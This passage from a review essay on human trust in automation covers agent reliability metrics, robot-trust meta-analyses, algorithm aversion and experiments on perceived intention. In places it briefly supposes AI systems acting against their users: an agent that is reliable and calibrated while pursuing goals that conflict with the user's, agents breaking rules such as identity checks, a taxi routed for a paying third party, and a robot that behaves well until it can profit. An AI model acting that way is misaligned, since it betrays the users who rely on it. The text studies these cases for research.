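where p is the agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs. The fog aid, which always succeeds on clear photographs and always fails on foggy ones, would score 1. The random aid, with a 90 per cent chance on every photograph, would score 0.64. GPT-5's record on METR's two-hour tasks would score at least about 0.67, because it got the same result every time on two-thirds of them. An agent that always failed would also score 1, so consistency is no use on its own. Other measures compare the steps an agent takes and the time and money it spends.

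Robustness, in the machine-learning sense, is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. To alter the conditions, the researchers injected faults into the agent's tools, changed the format of its data, and reworded its instructions without changing their meaning.

Predictability is how well an agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, then compared the ratings with the results. The predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks rules, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity, and how severe the violations are. They leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three scores, because an average could hide a rare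 catastrophe.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks and ran each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had verified. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

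Models often solved a task on one run but failed it on the next, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models estimated their average success rate more accurately than older ones did, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they would fail. Most handled faulty tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers only rephrased the instructions. Recent models were also clearly safer, breaking far fewer rules.

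Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability will improve automatically as models get better. They accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from that accurate. However, their measures are less independent of accuracy than they claim. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time scores at least 0.64 for consistency of outcomes, while one that is right half the time can score 0. Above 50 per cent accuracy, this minimum rises with accuracy, which makes it more striking that overall reliability has improved only slightly.

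The result also rests on only two benchmarks, and the researchers used only one software set-up for each. Faulty tests can also make agents look unreliable. Of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors, and many agents looked considerably better calibrated once those tasks were removed, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is credible for these tasks, but it is too early to treat it as a general law.

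### The old list and the new one

Researchers in the 1980s would have recognized much of this. Consistency is close to what Muir called predictability, but she meant consistency as the operator perceives it, while Rabanser and colleagues calculate it from records. Sheridan used robustness to mean that a machine could do a varied task, whereas Rabanser and colleagues test whether it can do the same task in different circumstances.

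Predictability has changed the most. Muir's operators had to forecast the pump's behaviour themselves, whereas the 2026 measure scores the agent's forecast of its own success. This might help the user a great deal, because a warning from the agent could alert her as the fog did in the earlier example. But she would then need to trust the agent's forecasts as well as its work.

Sheridan's familiarity and dependence have no counterpart in the new list because they describe the user. The list also has no counterpart to Muir's responsibility or Lee and See's purpose. The safety score counts broken rules and the harm they do, regardless of why the rules were broken, so it doesn't substitute for either. Rabanser and colleagues exclude value alignment from their study and warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants.

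## Why equal performance does not produce equal trust

People can trust two machines with the same performance record to different degrees, even if they never wonder whether either machine is meant to serve their interests. Experimenters have produced such differences by changing who seemed to be running a pump, what users knew about an aid's errors, and how patiently an aid gave advice. These results rule out the simple view that trust follows a machine's actual performance. It is less clear whether they rule out the strong competence thesis, which concerns performance as the user perceives it, because most of the experiments held only actual performance constant.

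### What the averages show

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, collected 29 studies of robots and pooled the usable results to estimate how much each factor matters to trust on average. Ten studies had usable correlations between trust and another factor, and 11 had usable comparisons between experimental conditions. The table gives the averages, with the number of studies in brackets.

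| Factor | Correlation with trust | Effect on trust in experiments (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| User | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

Performance includes reliability and false alarms. The other attributes include the robot's personality, how humanlike it is and how close it is to the user. Performance comes first in both columns, which supports the weak competence thesis, but less strongly than the ranking suggests. A correlation of 0.34 means performance accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The remaining 88 per cent includes measurement error as well as other causes. The experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies.

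The size of an effect also depends on how much the experimenter varies the factor. An experiment that compares robots that work 95 and 50 per cent of the time will probably find a larger effect than one that compares 95 and 90 per cent. Changes in a robot's reliability and changes in its personality can't be measured in a common unit, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.47 doesn't establish that performance matters more in general.

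The five correlational studies of performance also produced inconsistent results. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation, so the average result is a poor guide to what the next study will find. Nearly all the studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled measured trust by asking people about it once, after they had interacted with the robot. The researchers also left out studies of decision aids, which make up much of the research on automation.

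Hancock, Kessler and colleagues updated the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), keeping the three broad categories of human, robot and context and identifying further factors that significantly influence trust. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), the robot's attributes and performance again influenced trust more than the user's characteristics did, but the user's personality, culture and expertise also mattered. The tiny effects of human factors found in 2011 may therefore have reflected a shortage of studies, as the researchers suspected at the time.

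In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021) pooled data from 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms without a body. Reliability and anthropomorphism (humanlike qualities) both predicted trust. They concluded that some factors that influence trust have no bearing on the AI's performance. Peter Hancock, who worked on all three meta-analyses, described rigorous research on trust in AI as "threadbare" in a talk to the US National Academies. In his slides for the talk, *Trust in AI* (Hancock, 2021), he also warned that their model could be used to increase trust "even in malevolent systems".

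*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily a category's name can mislead. It calculated 36 effects from 21 studies and found an average of 0.33 (Hedges' g, which is close to d) after removing four extreme results. The average was 0.49 when people had to rely on a robot without knowing how competent it was, 0.26 both when the robot asked for personal information and in games with money at stake, and 0.13 when people were near a large, heavy robot.

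They take the first figure as a sign that performance is the best way to build trust. But the categories describe how the user was vulnerable, not what the experimenters changed. In the first category, some experimenters varied the robot's voice or gaze, one compared a robot with a tablet computer, and one varied whether the robot made neutral or vulnerable comments. That last change had an effect of 0.81, larger than most of the others. The four categories also did not differ significantly from each other, so the 0.49 is weak evidence that performance is the best way to build trust.

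Averages like these can at least roughly test the weak thesis. They could test the strong thesis only if the original experimenters had measured people's expectations separately from their trust.

### Trust before and during use

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation and sorted the factors that affect it into three layers of trust. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes dispositional trust as a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting. Situational trust depends on current circumstances, such as the risk of the task or how busy the user is. Learned trust is the user's evaluation of a particular system.

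*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* adds that Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust into two kinds. Initial learned trust exists before the person uses the system and may come from its reputation or from experience with similar machines. Dynamic learned trust forms during use. A new boiler operator may start out with high trust in a controller because a colleague recommended it, then lose that trust during her first shift.

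This division shows which differences in trust matter for the strong thesis. Suppose two operators use identical controllers and one trusts hers more because she trusts machines generally. One version of this tendency is what psychologists call the "machine heuristic", which *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes as seeing automation as safer and more trustworthy than people. The strong thesis is compatible with such differences between people, and with differences that arise from circumstances, such as one operator working during a storm. The relevant cases are those in which similar people, in similar circumstances, trust a system differently because of something about it other than how well they think it works.

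### The same controller, with and without a person

Stephan Lewandowsky, Michael Mundy and Gerard Tan (2000) came close to such a case. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of the pumps. Some believed they were handing over to an automatic controller, and others to another operator. The same automatic controller did the work in both conditions, so any difference had to come from participants' beliefs about it.

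Participants' trust in their partner was more closely related to their decision to hand over control when they thought the partner was a machine. When they thought the partner was human, they were also more likely to hand over control if they believed they seemed untrustworthy to that partner. The researchers suggested that people feel ultimately responsible for a plant they run with a machine, but think they share responsibility with a human colleague.

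An operator who worries about what a colleague thinks of him has a reason to hand over the pumps that is unrelated to how well the colleague runs them. The result is therefore a clear case of reliance that competence does not explain, but it is less clearly about trust. The operator might hand over the pumps to avoid an awkward scene, while trusting his partner no more than he would trust a machine.

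### An aid's manners

In 2004 Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller varied how politely an automated aid communicated as well as how reliable it was. They tested 16 people, some of them pilots, on a flight simulation. Participants flew and managed fuel by hand while the aid helped them diagnose engine faults. Its advice was correct for either six or eight faults out of ten.

The patient version of the aid gave five seconds' warning before offering advice, and gave no advice if the participant was already making the right check. It also waited for the participant to finish one query before raising the next. The impatient version interrupted without warning, told participants to do what they were already doing, and pressed them to move on too early.

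Participants diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable, and also when it was patient. Both changes significantly raised their trust. With a patient aid that was right 60% of the time, participants did almost as well as with an impatient aid that was right 80% of the time, and trust followed a similar pattern. The difference between those two conditions was not statistically significant, but with 16 participants that is only weak evidence that patience fully made up for the 20-percentage-point difference in reliability.

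Any interruption might have had the same effect, so the experimenters gave four more people general reminders, such as not to forget the engines, either politely or intrusively. Intrusiveness made no significant difference this time. The experimenters took this as evidence that rudeness, and not interruption alone, had caused the harm, but four people are far too few to show this.

A better objection from defenders of the competence view is that, although the two aids gave equally accurate advice, the impatient one was a worse aid because people made more mistakes when using it. Sheridan would have called it equally reliable but less useful. If participants trusted it less because it got in their way, they were judging its performance quite accurately.

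Differences in wording are harder to explain this way, because they need not disrupt anyone's work. Lee and See report that computers that tell people they "should definitely do this" appeal more to dominant users, while those that put "perhaps" before the same advice appeal more to submissive ones. The better explanation may still involve competence, since a dominant user may take "perhaps" as a sign of uncertainty. But people may also just like software that resembles them. The studies Lee and See cite measured acceptance, and people can accept software for that reason alone.

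### Seeing a machine make a mistake

Many people expect automation to be almost perfect, so an error can count more heavily against a machine than against a person. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) studied this expectation in three experiments with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students decided whether each of a series of slides of army land showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid helped them, making about half as many errors as they did in some conditions and about twice as many in others.

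At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even a good aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation was that the aid looked for humanlike shapes, which something like a tree's shadow could have. Students who knew this trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it performed worse than they did.

An explanation can therefore raise trust without improving the aid. Learning about the fog justified more trust in the fog aid because the user then knew when to take over. Knowing that shadows can look like soldiers helps only if the user can tell which shadows the aid will mistake for soldiers. Otherwise the explanation makes the errors seem understandable but no easier to catch, and users may go from relying on the aid too little (disuse) to relying on it too much (misuse).

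Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. In their five studies, the forecasts were of how well business students would do or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants first saw a statistical model, a human, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

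Human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 per cent more for the states. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less confident in it, and less likely to choose it, than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in a model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

A user who judges advisers only by competence can rationally lose more confidence in a machine than in a human after the same error. Suppose she thinks any adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. She believes a good machine errs 1 per cent of the time, a good human adviser 15 per cent, and a poor adviser of either kind 30 per cent. The table uses these invented figures to show, in per cent, what she should conclude after seeing a single error.

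| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy before the error | 84.5 | 77.5 |
| Probability that the adviser is good after the error | 3 | 33 |
| Expected accuracy after the error | 71 | 75 |

She trusts the machine more at first but less by the end, because she believes that good machines almost never err. The probabilities are calculated in the same way as for the aid that failed on an easy photograph. She reasons correctly from her belief about good machines, but the belief is mistaken.

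One error is a special case, though, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw a whole series of forecasts. Someone who has repeatedly watched a model beat a human should let that record outweigh her assumptions. A defender of the participants can reply that they were predicting future performance and thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Choosing the forecaster who is currently worse can make sense if you expect him to improve.

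Benedikt Berger and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this reply in an online forecasting experiment with 452 people. People relied less on an algorithm after they had seen it err, but they relied on it more if they had also seen it improve with experience. This supports the defence, since seeing an algorithm learn gives people evidence about its future performance.

### Evidence against a general aversion

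Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people often prefer algorithms. In one of their experiments, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but some participants believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers calculated the weight that each participant gave to the advice:

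weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward advice attributed to an algorithm, and 30% of the way toward advice attributed to people. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds and was advised 170 would therefore move to 159 in the first case and 156 in the second. The researchers called this "algorithm appreciation".

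The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, while participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies were put off by seeing the model perform. People seem to start with a high opinion of algorithms in tasks like these and lose it when they see errors.

In a more recent experiment with human and robot teammates, participants trusted the robot less at the start. Their trust fell more sharply after a human teammate's mistake than after a comparable mistake by the robot, and it recovered less fully. This reverses the usual pattern, in which people start with a high opinion of the machine and lose more confidence in it after an error. But it fits the idea that an error reduces trust most when people expected more of the partner who made it.

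The reversal makes algorithm aversion easier to explain by expectations that vary with the task and the machine than by a fixed attitude to machines. A maker who advertises an aid as nearly infallible will gain trust at first, but may lose more trust than that when the aid makes its first error.

### The defence from perceived competence

The best reply to all these experiments is that trust follows perceived competence, and that labels, explanations and manners affect trust by changing that perception. On this view, the experiments show only that people are bad at estimating how well machines perform, which is consistent with the strong thesis.

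The defence fits algorithm aversion well, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants lost confidence in the model's forecasts as well as choosing it less often. It can also explain Dzindolet and colleagues' result. If an aid marks an empty field as containing a soldier for no apparent reason, the user may suspect that it is broken and expect more errors. Knowing that the aid may have mistaken a tree's shadow for a soldier gives her a less worrying explanation.

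Humanlike features are a better test, since a name or a voice has no obvious connection with skill. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, reports that people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when Adam Waytz and colleagues gave it humanlike features. But *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* says that participants trusted the vehicle to perform more competently. The experiment supports the defence under the second description, but might count against it under the first.

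The defence is weaker for cues that affect only perceived goodwill. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant built into an online platform, mentions earlier work in which social cues in an interface changed how benevolent people thought the system was, but not how able or principled. If such a cue also raised trust, perceived ability could not explain the increase. However, a user might well find a friendly assistant more benevolent without trusting it more, so a researcher would have to measure trust as well. Experiments that vary a system's apparent aims test the point more directly.

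Lewandowsky and colleagues' result does not fit the defence at all, because an operator's worry about how he appears to his partner is not a belief about the partner's competence. A defender has to say that the worry affected reliance, not trust. That answer is legitimate because the strong thesis concerns trust. But if trust no longer explains whom people rely on, the thesis is less useful to anyone who wants to prevent misuse and disuse.

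Participants in Parasuraman and Miller's experiment may have trusted the impatient aid less because they thought it less accurate, because it actually got in their way, or because it annoyed them. Only the last explanation counts against the thesis, and we cannot tell from the published trust ratings whether it is the right one.

### What would settle it

An experimenter could separate these explanations by paying participants for accurate forecasts of the aid's success, like those that would measure its predictability, and asking about trust separately. The results could then go into an equation such as

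T = a + bP + cX

where T is trust, P is the participant's forecast of the aid's performance, and X is 1 for the patient aid and 0 for the impatient one. The strong thesis predicts that c is zero. Suppose that patience raises trust by 10 points out of 100 and the forecast by 5 percentage points, and that each point on the forecast is worth 1.2 points of trust. Better expectations then account for 6 of the 10 points, and c is 4.

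Even a clear result like this would leave room for doubt. People's forecasts are imperfect reports of what they expect, and if P is measured badly, some of its influence will show up in c, which could make the thesis look false even if it is true. Trust might also influence the forecasts, because someone who likes an aid may overestimate how well it will perform. The equation would then overstate the influence of competence and could appear to support a false thesis.

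A stronger design would make the two groups' forecasts equal instead of adjusting for differences. The experimenter would raise the impatient aid's accuracy until its users and the patient aid's users expected their aids to be right equally often. If both groups also expected to diagnose the same number of faults with their aid's help, but one group still trusted its aid more, that would be serious evidence against the strong thesis.

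The defence can be tested only if perceived competence is measured separately from trust. If the two measures overlap as much as ratings of dependability and trust did in Jieun Lee's pasteurisation experiments, the defence will succeed whatever the facts are. The same problem can affect a meta-analysis. One of the new predictors in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, performance expectancy, may be partly another name for trust rather than a cause of it.

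Some definitions of trust create the same circularity even without a questionnaire. Lee and See quote Rempel and his colleagues' definition of trust as an expectation related to the probability a person assigns to future events. If those events are a pump's successes, trust in the pump is a forecast of its performance, and no experiment could separate trust from the forecast. Lee and See avoid this by treating trust as an attitude, which they describe as an emotional evaluation of beliefs rather than a belief.

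A defender of competence-based models may object that what remains of trust once we remove the forecasts is only liking. We can also test this by comparing two operators who forecast the same success rate for their controllers, have the same amount of other work and would lose the same amount from a failure. If the one who reports more trust also checks the gauges less often, the remainder affects how she supervises the plant, whether we call it trust or liking.

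## When people judge what a system is trying to do

Changing an aid's manners or label only indirectly affects what people think of its aims. Other experimenters have varied the aims themselves. Xie and colleagues use "inferred intention" to mean a person's estimate of a robot's motives or decision-making criteria. This estimate can differ from what the robot is actually optimising, and people can form one whether or not the robot has intentions.

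### Four beliefs about intention

Research on inferred intention often merges several different beliefs. Suppose that a self-driving taxi never crashes or gets lost. Its passenger might still object to it in any of these ways:

| Belief | What it concerns | How the taxi could disappoint the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | How the system weighs one goal against another | It takes a slow, safe road when she would accept more risk |
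| Goodwill | Whether it serves the user or someone else | It makes a detour past a restaurant that pays the taxi company |
| Honesty | Whether what it tells the user is true | It promises to arrive in ten minutes when its own estimate is 20 |
| Moral rules | Whether it respects its obligations to everyone | It drives along the pavement to avoid a queue |

A taxi that drives on the pavement because its passenger is late shows her goodwill but breaks a moral rule. A taxi that announces the detour past the restaurant and explains who is paying for it is honest but shows little goodwill. A very cautious taxi might be honest, well-meaning and law-abiding, and still annoy a passenger who wants to catch a train.

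An experiment on one of these beliefs is therefore weak evidence about the others. Priorities are easiest to fit into the competence view, because a passenger in a hurry may call slow driving bad performance. Calling the pavement shortcut bad performance is much less natural, since it gets her there sooner.

### Malle and Ullman's scale

In 2017 the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman began to develop a questionnaire that measures trust in people, robots and animals. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) quotes their definition of trust, in which one party accepts vulnerability because it expects the other's future actions to show "some mix of performance (ability, reliability) and/or morality (honesty, integrity, and benevolence)". The "and/or" means that trust can rest on morality alone.

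Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, explain how they chose the questions. They expected to find two dimensions, one for trust that an agent can complete a task and one for trust that it will not put you at risk. They asked people to place 62 words and phrases between these two poles, but the answers formed four groups: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 words into anywhere from two to six groups, as they chose. Although fewer groups would have been less work, 74 per cent made at least four. The most common group names included "competent", "dependable", "moral", "honest" and "caring", so Ullman and Malle added benevolence as a fifth dimension.

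The current version has 20 items, which *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists in full:

| Type of trust | Dimension | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | Reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| | Competent | Competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral trust | Ethical | Ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
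| | Transparent | Transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| | Benevolent | Benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

The scale treats predictability as part of reliability, so it would not clearly distinguish the fog aid from the random aid. Its moral items cover goodwill, honesty and moral rules, but it has no item for priorities, so the passenger in a hurry could give her cautious taxi full marks on all 20 items and still wish she had taken a different taxi.

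It is less clear that people keep the five dimensions apart when they judge a particular robot. Malle and Ullman report that correlations between the dimensions are often above 0.5, and that statistical analyses typically find only two factors. One such analysis appears in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), for which Ullman and Malle gave 759 adults a short story about a robot at work. In one version, the robot chose suspicious travellers for pat-downs at an airport, and a month later it was disregarding the airport's procedures. In another, it completed its task seven times in ten at first, and later either ten times in ten or four. Participants rated the robot before and after the change.

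Ratings of reliability and capability changed together, accounting for 35 per cent of the variation in how ratings changed. Ratings of ethics and sincerity also changed together, accounting for another 29 per cent. This supports a division between performance and moral trust, but news about one quality also affected ratings of the others. The stories may have caused some of this overlap, because a robot that ignores the procedures for choosing travellers both breaks rules and does its job badly. In Ullman's later dissertation, information about an agent's kindness changed ratings of benevolence more than the other ratings, which is better evidence that people can tell the dimensions apart.

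People may also rate a robot's morality only because a questionnaire asks them to. In *Can you trust your trust measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) wanted to find out how truthful people think a robot is without planting the idea that robots can be truthful. They let participants mark questions as not applicable to a particular robot or to robots in general. Participants did this particularly for questions about the social side of trust, and the context affected which questions they thought could apply to robots at all. But the extra options made no significant difference to the average scores.

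Malle and Ullman offer a similar option, "does not fit", and find that people choose it more often for simple robots, especially for the moral items. One would expect this from the early competence-based models, since an operator would probably leave most of the moral items blank for a boiler controller. Malle and Ullman suggest that researchers may need only the performance items for automation such as self-driving cars, and the moral ones for social robots that can talk. The taxi's detour past the restaurant suggests that they draw the line in the wrong place, because a machine can serve someone other than its user without talking.

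### Sheridan's moral attributes

In 2019 Sheridan proposed six moral attributes to go with his seven objective ones. He argued that trust in automation would increasingly resemble trust in a person as machines became more intelligent. He took the six from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of human morality and gave each a meaning for machines, which the table shortens:

| Haidt's attribute | What it means for automation |
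|---|---|
| Care or harm | It allows for the user's aims and limitations, and does not injure the user |
| Liberty or oppression | It offers a choice of displays and controls, and tolerates mistakes |
| Fairness or cheating | It is consistent and does not demand more skill than the user has |
| Loyalty or betrayal | It remembers the user's style and adapts to it |
| Authority or subversion | It does as the user asks, with enough knowledge for the task |
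| Sanctity or degradation | It communicates politely and clearly |

Sheridan presents this concept without data, and the terms lose much of their moral meaning when applied to machines. Between people, betrayal means breaking a commitment, but a machine can avoid it in Sheridan's sense by remembering how the user likes to work. His example of a failure of care is a coffee maker that scalds a new user's fingers, which is a safety defect and requires no ill will. A boiler controller that wastes fuel because its maker sells fuel could still be polite, flexible and attentive to the operator's habits.

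Some of the moral content does survive. Under fairness, Sheridan says that a machine should not act against the user's apparent intentions unless safety is at significant risk, and that it should then explain why. He also expects people to differ more in what they trust as machines become more humanlike. Haidt found that care matters most to political liberals and liberty to libertarians, while social conservatives give the six attributes roughly equal weight. An easy test would be to remove the manual override from a controller. If Sheridan is right, libertarians' trust in it should fall more than liberals', even if both groups expect it to work equally well.

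### The drone experiment

Xie and colleagues separately measured people's beliefs about a machine's capability and about its priorities. They recruited 400 people online for a game in which a drone searched for targets, made maps and fought fires. Participants received $3, and a high score gave them a chance to win $10 more. Half believed they were working with a robot, and the others believed another player was steering the drone, but software made the choices in both cases.

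In each round the drone could go to one of two places. Participants said which they would choose, and predicted where the drone would go and whether it would succeed. They could then let it decide or give up some points to take control. In the search rounds they saw the result before rating the drone's ability, its willingness to take risks and their overall trust in it. They saw no results in the mapping and fire-fighting rounds, so they had to apply what they had learned from the search rounds.

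The experimenters gave the drone either high or low capability. The more capable drone succeeded 100 per cent of the time in clear weather, 83 per cent in rain and 66 per cent in a thunderstorm. The less capable one succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. They also made the drone either cautious or bold, by changing the value it gave to an outcome o:

U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) / α

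where α was 0.8 for the cautious drone and −0.2 for the bold one. Each drone chose the place where the average value of U was higher.

In an example with invented numbers, there are four targets in clear weather and six in a thunderstorm. A capable drone will find four targets in the clear area and an average of 3.96 in the storm, so the expected results are nearly equal. A cautious drone values the clear area at 1.20 and the storm at 0.82, while a bold drone values them at 6.13 and 7.66 and so flies into the storm. The two drones are equally capable and differ only in which option they rank higher.

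Participants noticed both differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the more capable drones an average of 0.52 for capability and the less capable ones 0.29. They rated the bold drones 0.66 for risk-taking and the cautious ones 0.42.

For the 200 people who thought they were working with a robot, the researchers related stated trust (T) to perceived capability (C) and perceived risk-taking (I):

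T = 0.21 + 0.42C + 0.18I

A capability rating 10 points higher (out of 100) therefore went with 4.2 points more trust, and a risk-taking rating 10 points higher went with 1.8 points more. This supports the weak competence thesis. But the equation uses one coefficient for risk-taking across all participants, although some liked risk and others did not. If those effects partly cancelled out, the coefficient of 0.18 understates how much the drone's priorities mattered.

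The model of participants' decisions does take their own preferences into account. It gives the logarithm of the odds that a participant would let the drone decide:

log odds = 1.36 + 0.94C − 1.80I + 2.46R − 2.35Q + 3.99QI

Q is 1 if the participant preferred the riskier place and 0 if she preferred the safer one. In the mapping task, where the risk was equal, Q recorded a preference for accuracy instead. R is the part of stated trust that capability and risk-taking do not explain. The effect of perceived risk-taking is −1.80 for someone who prefers the safer place and 2.19 (−1.80 + 3.99) for someone who prefers the riskier one, so perceived risk-taking makes the second person more likely to delegate.

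The next table shows the probability, in per cent, that an average participant would delegate, calculated from the equation assuming that C is 0.5 and R is 0. The calculation uses the average risk-taking ratings for the two kinds of drone.

| | Drone seen as cautious | Drone seen as bold |
|---|---|---|
| Participant prefers the safer place | 75 | 66 |
| Participant prefers the riskier place | 60 | 72 |

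By comparison, raising perceived capability from 0.29 to 0.52 increases the probability that a cautious participant delegates to a cautious drone only from 71 to 75 per cent. People's decisions to delegate therefore seem to have depended more on whether the drone shared their attitude to risk than on how capable they thought it was.

The researchers also removed parts of the model to see how much worse it became. They used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises both poor fit and unnecessary terms, so a lower score is better. Removing intention raised the score by 84, and removing capability raised it by 39. The comparison is not quite fair, because they appear to have dropped three terms with intention and only two with capability. This can be inferred from the gaps between these scores and those on a second criterion they report, which has a larger penalty for each term. The interaction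 with the participant's own preference is better evidence that priorities mattered. A model that used only stated trust scored 82 points worse, so it is risky to predict people's decisions from a single trust rating.

"Intention" in this experiment meant little more than appetite for risk. Participants had no reason to think the drone was lying, breaking rules or working for someone else. A defender of the competence view could also say that participants who prefer clear weather think flying into the storm is a bad bet, so a drone that does it seems to them to have poor judgement. Many participants probably saw it that way, since they were playing for points. But "competence" would then include agreement with the user about risk, and that definition is too broad for the strong thesis to be testable.

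Participants also trusted the supposed human partner more than the robot, although their ratings of the drone's capability did not differ significantly. They thought the human's aims were closer to their own. This seems to challenge the strong thesis directly, but the capability question was about the drone, not the human's decisions about where to send it. Participants may have expected a human to choose better, which would be a belief about competence. They also did not delegate significantly more often to the supposed human.

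Xie and colleagues designed the later tasks to see which beliefs would carry over from searching. Mapping required the same ability as searching, while fire-fighting involved the same kind of risk. Capability ratings changed by an average of 0.14 between searching and mapping, and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting. Ratings of intention changed by 0.22 and 0.16 respectively. A smaller change means more transfer, so beliefs about capability carried over more to mapping and beliefs about intention more to fire-fighting, as the researchers expected, though the differences are small. They write at one point that intention transferred more to mapping, but this contradicts their own figures and is probably a slip.

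### Failures of skill and failures of good faith

Research on robots that break people's trust comes fairly close to the proposed test with a faulty pump and two explanations, one innocent and one selfish. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a competitive game in which a robot broke a promise. The robot then described this as a failure of either competence or integrity, and either apologised or denied it.

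Participants were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot's broken promise appeared to be a failure of integrity and the robot denied it. The broken promise was the same in every condition, so its effect on the game cannot explain the difference. But the apparent reason for it mattered in combination with the robot's response, so it is hard to say how much apparent bad intention contributed on its own. Retaliation is also an imperfect measure of trust, because an angry player may punish a robot whose next move she can predict.

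In *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021), Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues planned a more direct comparison. They wanted to know whether a moral failure and an equally large performance failure in a search and rescue task would affect trust differently. A follow-up, *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022), defined the size of a failure by its effect on the individual and team scores. In 2024, Khavas and colleagues published results from 100 people who did an online search task with a robot. The moral violation damaged trust more than a performance failure with the same consequences.

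This is a serious difficulty for any model in which trust depends only on how much damage a machine has done. The strong thesis is harder to refute, because equal damage in the past does not imply equal damage in the future. Suppose the user loses ten points each time the robot fails. If she thinks it made a mistake, she might expect it to fail again in one round out of ten, losing her an average of one point per round. If she thinks it took the points for itself, she might expect it to do so in half the remaining rounds, losing her an average of five. It would be reasonable for her to trust the robot less in the second case, even if she cared only about her score.

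Under this defence, the user bases her forecast on what she believes about the robot's motives, not on its record, which is the same in both cases. Perceived performance may still be the last step before trust, as the strong thesis requires, but a researcher who measured only the robot's reliability could not predict how the user would perceive its performance.

Motives may also explain why some kinds of trust are harder to repair. In an experiment whose abstract appears in the online archive CPS-VO, participants' opinion of a robot partner's performance fell after it broke their trust and recovered when it behaved well again. Their opinions of its process and purpose, Lee and See's other two bases of trust, also fell but did not recover. That makes sense, because good performance is strong evidence that someone has fixed a fault, but a partner with bad motives might behave well until it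 could gain by behaving badly.

Some of the evidence is weaker. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) used Malle and Ullman's scale to track people's trust in a small humanoid robot. After the robot violated their trust, moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003) but performance trust did not (p = 0.07). The researchers had to discard data from ten of the 24 participants because of technical problems, and with only 14 people left, a p-value of 0.07 does not show that performance trust was unaffected. Overall trust rose again after the researchers tried to repair it, so the loss of trust after a breach of faith is not always permanent.

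### Stated intent and apparent warmth

A maker can also tell people what a robot is meant to prioritize. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Joseph Lyons and colleagues showed people a video of a robot guard that checked visitors' credentials and used a nonlethal weapon on one of them. They varied how reliable the robot was and what they told participants about its social intent. Reliability affected both trust, meaning participants' willingness to be vulnerable to the robot, and ratings of its trustworthiness. Stated intent affected only the ratings.

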